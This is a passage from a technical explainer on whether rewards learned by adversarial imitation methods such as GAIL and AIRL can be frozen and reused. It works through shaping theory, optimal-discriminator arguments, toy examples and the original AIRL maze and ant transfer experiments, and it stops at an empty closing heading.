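# Can Rewards Learned by Adversarial Imitation Be Reused?

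## What reusing a discriminator's reward would mean

Adversarial imitation learning methods train an agent, usually a simulated robot, to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. While the agent practises, a classifier learns to tell its behaviour from the expert's, and the classifier's output serves as the agent's reward. By the end of training, the agent behaves much like the expert, and users normally keep it and discard the classifier. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether the discarded classifier contains a useful record of what the expert was trying to achieve.

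In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action a (a set of motor torques), and arrives in a next state s'. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state. They include the agent's own body, so shortening a robot's leg changes the dynamics just as moving a wall does. The reward is a number attached to each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

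People usually write the reward by hand, and this is often the hard part. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something difficult to put into a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available.

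Even when the policy already does the job, a learned reward can be useful for adapting to changes and for understanding the expert's goals. Fu and colleagues name both uses. A policy is a set of responses to states, and the responses that suited one robot may be useless after someone fits it with different wheels. A reward for reaching the loading bay still applies, and the robot can train on it again with its new wheels. A reward might also reveal what the expert wants, which matters to anyone trying to predict the expert or to check what a machine has learned from the demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats computing a policy as the main application of a learned reward, and any reward whose best policy is the right one will do for that purpose. Inferring the expert's goal requires more, because very different-looking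 rewards can share a best policy.

### The training loop

The first of the two methods that matter most here did not set out to produce a reusable reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, pointed out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods were very expensive to run, because they solved a whole reinforcement learning problem inside each step of the search for a reward, and that the usual aim was imitation anyway. Their method, GAIL, goes for the policy directly. The second method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, comes from Fu and colleagues, who wanted the reward back. Both run the same loop:

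1. Run the current policy in the environment and store the transitions it produces.
2. Train the classifier, called the discriminator, on a mixture of expert transitions (labelled 1) and the learner's (labelled 0). Its output D is the estimated probability that a transition is the expert's.
3. Convert D into a reward for each of the learner's transitions.
4. Update the policy with reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon used an optimizer that limits how far the policy can move in one update.
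5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy. The expert data stay the same throughout.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates one round of training with example scores. The discriminator gives an expert trajectory 0.9 and a learner trajectory 0.3. The policy update raises the learner's score to 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour and lowers the score to 0.5, so the learner's reward falls even though its behaviour has not changed. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, call this kind of reward non-stationary, and much of the doubt about reuse comes from this property.

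The usual conversion in GAIL is −log(1−D). (Ho and Ermon label the learner 1 and minimise a cost of log D, which comes to the same thing.) AIRL uses log D − log(1−D). With natural logarithms the two give:

| D | GAIL: −log(1−D) | AIRL: log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

GAIL's reward is never negative, while AIRL's is symmetric around D = 0.5. With an ideal discriminator, both depend on the ratio of how often the expert visits a state-action pair to how often the learner does, and log D − log(1−D) is the logarithm of that ratio. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formulas in terms of this ratio. AIRL's rewards the learner for pairs that the expert visits more often and penalises it equally for pairs that the learner visits more often. GAIL's gives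 an incentive only on pairs the learner visits too rarely. Because the learner's visit frequency is the denominator in both cases, a good action earns a poor reward if the learner already takes it too often. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

AIRL tries to take the learner back out of the ratio. Its discriminator has a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

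where f is a trained network and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the programmer can simply look up. Dividing D by 1−D leaves exp(f)/π(a|s), so the reward log D − log(1−D) works out as f − log π(a|s). Suppose the policy takes some action with probability 0.2 and exp(f) is 0.6. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, about 1.1. If the policy comes to take that action with probability 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to zero, with f unchanged. The part of the reward that moved is the −log π(a|s) term, and summed over a trajectory that term is a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. Training on f plus such a bonus is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard variant of the ordinary kind. So f has the role of a reward in its own right, and one could hope to keep it after the policy that trained alongside it has gone.

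### Shaping, and why a correct reward can fail elsewhere

A reward that explains the expert's behavior perfectly may still differ from the expert's own reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, this change, called potential-based shaping, is the only one guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

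This is because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The γΦ(s') added at one step offsets the Φ(s) subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so a demonstration provides no way to distinguish the ground-truth reward, on which the expert trained, from any of its shaped versions.

A small example shows the problem this causes. A robot stands at a junction with two buttons. In the source environment, where it learns the reward, the left button takes it to room A and the right button takes it to room B. It spends one step in the room, and then the episode ends. The ground-truth reward is 1 for the step in room A and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, pressing left is worth 0.9 and pressing right is worth 0.

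Let Φ be the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward that the best policy collects from there on: 0.9 at the junction, 1 in room A, 0 in room B and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are then:

- pressing left at the junction: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- pressing right at the junction: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9
- the step in room A: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- the step in room B: 0 + 0 − 0 = 0

Suppose the learned reward takes only the state and the action as input, so it stores only these four numbers. It correctly trains the robot to press left, and the gap between the two buttons is still 0.9. Then an electrician swaps the wires. In this target environment, where someone wants to reuse the reward, pressing left takes the robot to room B and pressing right takes it to room A, but the four stored numbers have not changed.

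| Button | Source: room | Source: true return | Source: shaped return | Target: room | Target: true return | Target: shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 0.9 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 |
| Right | B | 0 | −0.9 | A | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The shaped reward still favours the left button, so the robot ends up in the wrong room. Room A, which the expert was trying to reach, scores the same as room B, so a person who inspected the four numbers to find out what the expert wanted would conclude that it wanted to avoid the right-hand button.

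The shaping term caused the failure only because the old wiring was built into it. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) states that shaping preserves the best policy only while the next state in the formula is the one the environment actually produces. If the learned reward had taken the actual next state as an input, pressing left after the rewiring would have scored −0.9 and pressing right 0, and the robot would have gone to room A.

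According to *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), the log-probability of the expert's policy is exactly a shaped version of the ground-truth reward. A function that only records which actions the expert favours in each state is therefore a legitimate reward in the environment where the expert acted. The paper's method fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, then uses that policy's log-probabilities as the initial reward for adversarial training. This is a sensible way to speed up imitation in one environment, but the initial reward describes the expert's goal no better than the policy it came from.

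Shaping also allows a cautious form of reuse. Ni and colleagues use a learned reward as the potential Φ in a shaping term added to a new task's own reward. The learned reward can then help the agent explore, and even if it is misleading, the best policy for the new task stays the same.

### Which part to freeze

To freeze a reward is to stop updating its parameters and train on it as it stands. In GAIL the only candidate is D, and freezing it normally means keeping −log(1−D). AIRL offers more choice, because Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

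f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. The shaping term is meant to absorb whatever shaping the discriminator needs, leaving g free of it. One can then freeze f, g alone, or even the whole training reward f − log π(a|s), though this last option makes the new reward depend on the old policy.

In theory, f and g have the same best policy, leaving aside a leftover term where an episode is cut off. This follows from the 1999 theorem, because h takes the actual next state as input, which makes f a potential-based shaping of g in every environment, however badly h is trained. In practice, a policy may learn faster from one than from the other. The input to g matters more than the choice between f and g. If g takes the action as input, it can encode the preference for the left button by itself, and h need not encode any of it. If g takes only the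 state, it has a single value for the junction, whichever button the robot presses, so any preference has to come from the difference between the rooms. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict g to the state when they want to move a reward to a new environment, and they prove that under certain conditions this recovers the ground-truth reward up to a constant. For plain imitation, they let g depend on the action too.

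Published comparisons differ in what they treat as the learned reward. The documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* for imitation, a standard open-source library, distinguishes the reward used for training alongside the discriminator from the reward used for training a policy afterwards. For GAIL, the library uses −log(1−D) for both. For AIRL, it trains on the shaped network f and returns g for later use. Ni and colleagues make the reward or discriminator of every competing method state-only, including GAIL's. They also describe AIRL inconsistently. Their introduction lists it among the methods whose reward is discarded because it is useless for training a new policy, but their comparison table lists it as recovering a reward. A failure of "the AIRL reward" may therefore refer to f, g with actions or g without them, and a result about one does not automatically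 apply to the others.

### Three tests of reuse

Claims that an adversarial reward "works" can mean three things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. **Guidance:** the reward, updated every round, steers the policy that trains beside it.
2. **Retraining:** the frozen reward alone trains a newly initialised policy in the source environment.
3. **Transfer:** the frozen reward trains a policy in a target environment with different dynamics.

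These methods can pass the guidance test. Ho and Ermon tried GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and on most of the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. When Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations of a four-legged "ant" running, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, against 1,538 for the expert. Fu and colleagues add that such benchmarks amount, in a sense, to "testing on the training set".

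Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function, which during adversarial training only has to point the learner in a better direction from where it currently is. If that direction is slightly wrong, the next round of classifier training can correct it. When a new policy is trained on a frozen discriminator, this correction is no longer available. The new policy starts by acting randomly, so the reward has to rank clumsy behaviours sensibly as well as nearly expert ones, although the discriminator saw mostly nearly expert behaviour in its final rounds of training. Luo and colleagues call this problem policy dependence and argue that a discriminator taken from the end of training may give a random policy the wrong rewards. Later in training, the new policy is still optimising against the same fixed reward, so if some odd behaviour scores too highly, nothing will lower its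 score.

Transfer adds the problem of dynamics dependence, as in the swapped-wires example. The four numbers in that example would pass the retraining test, since any competent learner in the source environment would end up pressing left, but they fail as soon as the wiring changes. Fu and colleagues define a property that would rule this out. A learned reward is disentangled with respect to a given set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the ground-truth reward under every one of them. This definition is all-or-nothing, but experiments can only produce scores. The experimenter trains a new policy on the frozen reward in the target environment, then scores that policy with the ground-truth reward, which the imitation method had no access to.

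A transfer score is hard to interpret without comparisons. Fu and colleagues report two: the old imitation policy moved over unchanged, and a policy trained in the target environment on the ground-truth reward. Without the first, it is hard to tell whether the learned reward added anything to the policy. Without the second, a low score might only mean that the new environment is hard. Retraining in the source environment is just as useful. A transfer experiment normally starts a new policy as well as changing the dynamics, so either could cause a poor result, and only retraining under the old dynamics can separate them.

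## Why a perfectly trained discriminator says nothing

Fu and colleagues argue against reusing GAIL's discriminator as a reward because, at the optimum, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. If so, the frozen discriminator from a completely successful run gives every behaviour the same reward, so it fails the retraining test before transfer is even considered. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a generator that learns to produce images and other data by training against a classifier, and the proof applies to policies almost unchanged.

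### The optimal discriminator

Write ρ_E(s,a) for the expert's visit frequency, meaning how often the expert is in state s and takes action a there, with later steps of an episode counting for less. Write ρ_π(s,a) for the learner's. Classifier training looks for the D that maximises the sum, over all state-action pairs, of

ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)).

The first term rewards a high D where the expert goes, and the second rewards a low D where the learner goes. Suppose the discriminator can set its output for each pair without affecting any other pair, as a look-up table can. (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the assumption in those terms.) Then each pair is a separate problem with one unknown. The slope of the expression with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1−D). This is positive when D is small, negative when D is large, and zero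 where ρ_E(1−D) = ρ_π D, which gives

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

When the expert and the policy take an action equally often, D* is 0.5, whether that action is common or rare.

GAIL trains its policy towards this point. Ho and Ermon substitute D* back into the sum and obtain, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The policy is trained to minimize this distance. Ho and Ermon also cite an earlier result that only one policy can produce a given set of visit frequencies, so a learner that brings the distance to zero has the expert's policy, and its discriminator is flat.

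### One state, two actions

Suppose a robot pulls one of two levers, and the episode ends. The ground-truth reward is 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) for the left lever and 0 for the right. The expert trained on this reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which in a one-step problem makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The odds are therefore 4 to 1, so the expert pulls left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2. Because there is only one state, these probabilities are also the visit frequencies.

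The table gives the optimal discriminator against each of three learners and the resulting log-ratio reward, log D − log(1−D). The last two columns give the result of freezing that reward and training a new policy on it, using ordinary reinforcement learning in the first column and adding an entropy bonus with the same weight as the expert's in the second. Each pair of numbers lists the value for left first, then right.

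| Learner | D* | Frozen reward | New policy, no bonus | New policy, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.615 / 0.286 | 0.470 / −0.916 | always left | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.471 / 0.667 | −0.118 / 0.693 | always right | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | no preference | 0.50 / 0.50 |

The learner that pulls the levers at random produces the best reward of the three. Its log-ratio is log π_E − log 0.5, and since log 0.5 is the same for both levers, the reward doesn't distort the expert's preferences. Some later methods use this by giving the discriminator negative examples that never vanish.

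The second learner pulls the left lever too often, with probability 0.9 instead of the expert's 0.8. During training, a reward that favours the right lever corrects this by moving the learner back towards 0.8. But if that reward is frozen and used to train a new policy, the policy learns to prefer the right lever, which the expert pulls less often.

When the learner matches the expert, both levers get the same reward, so a new policy can learn nothing from it. Without an entropy bonus, the new policy stays wherever its random initialisation put it, and with one, it settles at even odds. GAIL's −log(1−D) also rises with D, so in every row it ranks the levers in the same order as the reward in the table, and at the match it gives 0.693 for either lever. A better imitator therefore does not necessarily produce a better frozen reward. In this example, the worst reward comes from the learner that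 overshot, the best comes from the one that had learned nothing, and the perfect imitator's reward does not distinguish between the levers.

A constant reward can still produce a respectable score, which complicates any experiment on reusing learned rewards. According to *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), a constant reward can even outperform the usual adversarial ones in some environments. This happens because longer episodes collect more reward. At 0.693 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a 1,000-step episode has a discounted return of about 69, and a 10-step episode about 6.6. If episodes end when the robot falls over, a new policy trained on this constant will learn to stay upright, even though the reward contains no information from the expert. On a walking task, staying upright may account for a good part of the ground-truth score.

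Negative rewards encourage an agent to end an episode early. This is probably why Chirra and colleagues found that AIRL's formula, which gives mostly negative rewards, did poorly on a set of small arcade games. Their robot tasks avoid the problem because every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps.

### A bonus for randomness changes the endpoint

GAIL's objective has an optional entropy bonus with weight λ, and when λ is above zero, training no longer settles at a flat discriminator. In the lever example, the discriminator rewards both levers equally at a perfect match, so only the bonus affects the learner, pushing it towards choosing each lever equally often. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *C-GAIL* by modelling GAIL's training as a system of differential equations. They show that the state in which the policy equals the expert's and D is one half everywhere can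 be an equilibrium only when λ is zero. With an entropy term, training that reached this state would drift away from it.

Training with an entropy bonus can instead settle where the learner is slightly more random than the expert and the remaining difference in reward between the actions exactly balances the bonus. For the levers with λ = 0.1, the learner settles at probabilities of about 0.76 for left and 0.24 for right, and GAIL's reward is about 0.720 for left and 0.605 for right. Freezing that reward and training a new policy on it with the same bonus gives 0.76 and 0.24 again. This is an instance of a theorem by Ho and Ermon, which states that when inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus reaches its optimum, running reinforcement learning on the resulting cost returns the same policy that the joint optimisation found.

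A fully converged GAIL discriminator is uninformative only without the bonus. With the bonus, the two levers' rewards differ by λ times the logarithm of the learner's odds, but this difference is small in practice. Ho and Ermon used no bonus in eight of their nine tasks and tried λ = 0.001 in the ninth, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. At that λ, the lever rewards would differ by about 0.0014, and a neural network's ordinary errors would probably hide a difference that small.

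### What AIRL keeps

AIRL's discriminator, exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), must equal the same D* at its optimum. For the levers, exp(f) must then equal the expert's probability of each action, whatever the learner does. All three learners in the table therefore lead to the same f, −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right. Maximum-entropy training on this f gives a new policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the expert's.

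With more than one state, the separation is less clean. Solving for f gives log π_E(a|s) plus the logarithm of how often the expert visits the state divided by how often the learner does. This second term still depends on the learner, and it disappears only when the learner visits every state as often as the expert does. At that point f = log π_E, the result that Fu and colleagues derive. The discriminator then gives the same output everywhere, as GAIL's does, but f still varies, and it passes the retraining test, at least in theory.

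Fu and colleagues identify this f as the expert's advantage function. The advantage of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the value of the state. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the log of the sum of the exponentials of these totals over all actions. For the levers, that is log(4 + 1) = 1.609. Subtracting it from the ground-truth rewards of 1.386 and 0 gives −0.223 and −1.609, the same two numbers as before. Under maximum-entropy training, an action's advantage always equals the log of the expert's probability of taking it, because the expert's probabilities are the exponentials of the totals, scaled to add up to 1, and subtracting the value before exponentiating does this scaling.

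An advantage combines an action's immediate reward with the rewards it leads to later. Suppose the left lever now also opens a door to room A and the right lever a door to room B, the robot spends one step in the room, and there is no discounting. One expert receives a reward of 1.386 only for pulling the left lever, and a second receives the same reward only for being in room A. Both pull left 80% of the time, so both produce the same f: −0.223 for left, −1.609 for right, and 0 in each room, where the only available action has probability 1.

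If the doors are swapped, the first expert's goal still requires pulling left 80% of the time, but the second's now requires pulling right 80% of the time. A new policy trained on f pulls left in both cases. More demonstrations from the original layout would not help, because the two experts behave identically there.

Fu and colleagues call this f a "heavily *entangled*" reward because it scores each action by what the optimal policy did in the source environment. The four shaped rewards in the earlier two-button example were also advantages, and they failed for the same reason. A state-only g can represent the preference for the left lever only as a preference about rooms, which is right for the second expert and wrong for the first. Restricting g to states therefore helps only when the expert's goal concerns states.

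*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) makes the link between f and a policy explicit. Its discriminator uses a second policy's probabilities in place of exp(f) and compares them with the learner's. The classification loss trains this second policy, and the discriminator is optimal when the second policy behaves as the expert does. The user can then copy the second policy to the learner without any reinforcement learning. If a policy can replace f with no loss of information, an unrestricted f contains little beyond the expert's behavior in the source environment.

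### How far the argument reaches

The one-half result means that a trained discriminator is not guaranteed to carry a useful signal. A particular discriminator may still carry one, because the proof assumes an unrestricted discriminator, unlimited data and full convergence, and real training runs meet none of these conditions.

Finite data may be the most serious gap. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, most of the frequencies estimated from an expert's demonstrations will be exactly zero. Joint angles and speeds are continuous, so the learner will almost never exactly match a demonstrated state and action. A look-up table trained on such samples would output 1 for every recorded expert pair and 0 for every recorded learner pair, however well the learner imitated. The best possible discriminator on finite data is therefore far from flat. A network avoids this only because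 it must give similar outputs to similar inputs, and because each round of training gives it few updates. Many implementations also penalise steep changes in its output.

A discriminator can become perfect after little training. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk using adversarial motion priors, a relative of GAIL that compares changes of state and ignores actions. They stopped updating the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 updates the discriminator could distinguish expert from learner perfectly, and its output on the learner's movements quickly fell to zero. Such a discriminator is also useless to the learner, because it gives nearly everything the learner does the same low score.

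Full runs on this task lasted 60 million samples, so the test covers less than the first tenth of training and doesn't show whether a finished policy would be as easy to spot. Diwan and colleagues also think it is still unclear why adversarial imitation works as well as it does. One possibility they raise is that the learner's behaviour keeps changing, so the discriminator never has time to become perfect.

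Convergence is doubtful too. Luo, Pearce and colleagues ran a widely used variant of GAIL on five simulated robots and saw its scores oscillate. For the reaching arm, the score kept spiking even after it matched the expert's. Chirra and colleagues estimated the log-ratio for the pairs that a GAIL learner visited while training on one of the arcade games. A large share lay between −1 and 0, which corresponds to a D between 0.27 and 0.5. These figures pool the whole of training, so they don't isolate the discriminator's behavior late in training. But a run stopped while still oscillating will leave some reward differences behind, and the second row of the lever table shows that those differences can point the wrong way.

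*C-GAIL*'s method for steadying training may make the learned reward harder to reuse. Luo, Pearce and colleagues add a penalty to the discriminator's training that grows with the square of the distance between its output, D, and one half. By the end of training, the penalty had more than halved the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of states on all five robots. But it also pulls D directly towards one half everywhere. They measured only imitation, so the harm to a frozen reward is a guess, but the penalty that steadies imitation seems to flatten the differences in reward that a second policy would need to learn from.

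The proof also doesn't cover states that neither the expert nor the imitating policy visits. In those states ρ_E and ρ_π are both zero, so D* is zero divided by zero and the discriminator's output has no effect on its training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore do not require the discriminator to be defined there. A new policy visits many such states early in training, while it still performs poorly, and if the reward is frozen, nothing corrects its values there.

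Suppose the robot has a third lever that the expert never pulls, and that the learner tried early on and then gave up. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for the first two levers and unconstrained for the third. If the network still outputs 0.1 for the third lever from the early rounds, maximum-entropy training on the frozen log-ratio reward gives a policy that pulls the levers with probabilities of roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. This policy doesn't reflect which of the first two levers the expert preferred, but it rarely pulls the third, which might be most of what matters on a real robot. If the output has instead drifted up to 0.9, the new policy pulls the third lever 82% of the time.

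Which of these a real discriminator resembles more depends on what the network happens to output away from its training data. Diwan and colleagues tested theirs on expert movements distorted by increasing amounts. The average output fell as the distortion grew, as a useful reward should, but individual outputs varied widely around that average at every level of distortion.

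## The original AIRL transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards learned by AIRL still work when the dynamics change in three settings: small random environments, a maze whose wall moves, and a four-legged robot that loses the use of two legs. In each setting, they ran AIRL in the source environment, froze the learned reward, and trained a new policy on it in the target environment. For the maze and the robot, they also trained a comparison policy on the ground-truth reward in the target environment.

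In every setting, the AIRL experiments compared a state-only reward with one that also takes the action as input. If the paper's analysis is right, the state-action reward should end up close to the expert's advantage function and stop working once the dynamics change. The state-only reward might still work.

### Random environments

The smallest test has 16 states and 4 actions, with transition probabilities that Fu and colleagues drew at random. The agent starts in state 1. It receives a reward of 1 for any action it takes in state 0 and no reward in other states, so the best policy returns to state 0 as often as the transitions allow.

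The small environments had few enough states to use soft value iteration, which computes the best maximum-entropy policy directly from the table of transition probabilities. A low score there points to a problem with the reward, whereas a low score for a robot may mean only that training got stuck, because its policy has to be learned by trial and error.

State-only AIRL recovered the ground-truth reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. The state-action version recovered a shaped reward, as the theory predicts. Fu and colleagues then replaced the transition probabilities and computed a new policy for each reward. The policy from the state-only reward was optimal, while the one from the state-action reward was only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

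That second result is roughly what we would expect from an advantage function, which scores each action by where it led under the old transitions. But redrawing every transition is an unusually severe change. A robot with new wheels still moves forward when its motors turn, and an advantage function learned on the old wheels could still score most actions correctly. The random environments show that a state-action reward can fail almost completely, but they provide little evidence of how badly it would do after a more ordinary change.

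### A maze with a moving wall

In the maze, the agent is a point mass, a dot that moves around a two-dimensional floor. A wall stands between its starting position and the goal. The agent has to go around the wall on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment. The goal is in the same place in both.

For the maze and the robot, Fu and colleagues trained all policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. Ho and Ermon had used the same optimizer for GAIL. Fu and colleagues also added a third method, generative adversarial network guided cost learning (GAN-GCL), the method AIRL was developed from. GAN-GCL's discriminator has the same form as AIRL's but classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Earlier work had described GAN-GCL only in theory, and Fu and colleagues believed they were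 the first to test it.

The table gives the mean ground-truth scores over five runs. Higher is better, and in the maze that means closer to zero.

| Carried over to the target environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
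| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Ground-truth reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward did almost as well as the ground-truth reward. The state-action reward scored −31.2 and the ground truth scored −8.45, and the state-only reward closed 98% of that gap. It was the only learned reward that consistently got the agent to the goal.

A new policy trained on the state-action AIRL reward did slightly worse than GAIL's old policy, moved without retraining into the new maze. Fu and colleagues report that the state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old route, which the wall now blocked.

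Removing the action from the reward's input does not guarantee that the reward will transfer. A reward based only on position could still be high all along the left-hand route because the expert went that way, and it would then lead a new agent into the wall, as the state-action rewards did. To check for this, Fu and colleagues plotted the learned state-only reward over the maze floor and found little shaping.

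### An ant with two disabled legs

The robot is a simulated ant that has to run forwards. In the target environment, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reuses the task, explains that each joint has a gear ratio that converts the policy's command into a torque. The ratio is 150 for a working joint and 1 for a disabled one, so the same command produces 150 times less torque in a disabled joint.

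The healthy ant runs sideways. According to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the disabled ant cannot move sideways, so even a faithful copy of the healthy ant's gait is useless. GAIL's policy, which was close to optimal on the healthy ant, failed to move the disabled one forward, as did every policy trained on a state-action reward.

The state-only AIRL reward produced a policy that moved the ant forward and scored 130.3. The ant turns its body, then crawls by pushing with its two hind legs. In the paper, Fu, Luo and Levine describe it as turning to face the direction of travel, but on their project page they describe it as turning around and crawling backwards. No demonstration contained this gait. The new policy must have found it by optimising the reward, so the reward captured something more general than the expert's movements.

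Together with the maze result, this is good evidence for the 2017 paper's central claim. New policies were trained successfully under changed dynamics with a frozen state-only reward, on tasks where rewards that included the action failed. Even one such success shows that an adversarial reward can remain useful without the policy it was trained with.

The original AIRL transfer experiments show much less than the definition of a disentangled reward requires, because Fu and colleagues tested only one new environment for each of the two continuous tasks. They moved a wall in one task and disabled a pair of legs in the other.

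### How good is 130.3?

The score of 130.3 is best compared with the 315.5 reached by a policy trained on the ground-truth reward itself with the disabled legs. The expert scored 1,538 on the healthy benchmark ant, but most of the drop from that score comes from the damage to the ant.

In the ant experiment, the learned reward achieved about 41% of the ground-truth score with zero as the baseline, a convenient but not especially principled choice. With a baseline of −41.4, the score of the state-action AIRL reward, the figure rises to 48%. On either scale, the ant result is much weaker than the maze result, and the experiment doesn't show why.

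One possibility is that the reward was already flawed before the ant's legs were changed. On the benchmark version of the healthy ant, where the reward was still being updated, state-only AIRL scored 1,089, about 71% of the expert's score. Another possibility is that the learned reward was harder to optimise with TRPO than the ground-truth reward, even if both have the same best policy.

The disabled ant also spends its time in unfamiliar postures. A healthy ant rarely drags two short, limp legs, so the discriminator would have seen few such states from either the expert or the learner, and g's outputs there are extrapolations. This is less of a problem in the maze, where an untrained agent wandering around can easily visit both sides, giving the discriminator some data about the route the new policy will need.

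Five runs are few for a result like this, and the table gives only their mean. If a successful run scored 315.5 and a failed one −41.4, two successes out of five would average about 101 and three would average about 173. The reported 130.3 lies between these, so all five ants may have crawled slowly, or some may have crawled well while others got nowhere. The two cases would call for different remedies. The table also doesn't show whether a "run" means learning a new reward each time or training several policies on one reward. Later work, including *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has rerun both tasks. Ni and colleagues used the original ant code and could not match the published AIRL performance.

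GAN-GCL's state-only reward failed on both tasks, which shows that leaving out the action is not sufficient for transfer. But this failure is less informative than it seems, because the reward was unlikely to transfer when GAN-GCL imitated poorly even on the original task. It scored 461 on the healthy ant, and Fu and colleagues found that its trajectory-level discriminator overfitted easily.

### The missing GAIL reward

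In every row except GAIL's and the last, Fu and colleagues trained a new policy in the target environment on a learned reward. For GAIL, they ran the original policy there without retraining it. They never froze GAIL's discriminator and trained a new policy on −log(1−D), in the maze or on the ant, so this row doesn't show whether GAIL's reward can be reused.

The AIRL paper describes GAIL as "unable to re-optimize the learned reward" when the environment changes, and presents the experiments as an illustration. The experiments instead show that an imitation policy fails when the route is blocked or the legs stop working, as one would expect. AIRL also gets a round of training in the target environment, while GAIL gets none. That is a reasonable way to show why someone might want a reward instead of a policy, but it doesn't compare two rewards.

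Fu and colleagues argued that a fully converged GAIL discriminator is flat, so they may have seen no point in testing it. But they also had a theoretical reason to expect the state-action AIRL reward to fail, and they still tested it.

The table's closest substitute for GAIL's reward is the state-action AIRL reward, because GAIL's discriminator also takes the state and the action. Its failure makes it plausible that GAIL's reward would have failed too. This evidence is weak because AIRL divides out the learner's own action probabilities and GAIL does not, so the two frozen rewards could differ a lot even after training on the same demonstrations. GAIL's reward might have been worse, for instance because it was nearly flat, or it might still have favored the goal enough to be useful.

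Fu and colleagues also did not test whether any of the maze or ant rewards could train a new policy in the source environment. In an appendix, they note that rewards taken from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch, and that they mixed in samples from earlier policies to reduce this problem. Without the source-environment test, a failed transfer could mean that the reward cannot train a new policy in any environment.

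In the maze, the state-action AIRL reward more likely failed because it depended on the old dynamics, since the agent headed for the old route and so had evidently learned something from the reward. The ant's failure to move forward is harder to interpret, because its policy could have been attempting the old sideways gait or could have received no usable guidance. Retraining a healthy ant on the same frozen reward would have shown which explanation was right.

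*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining without changing the dynamics, in a simulation of Arctic shipping routes. New policies reached 62% of held-out goals with GAIL's frozen reward and 81% with AIRL's state-only g, compared with 9% for random moves.

### What the restriction costs

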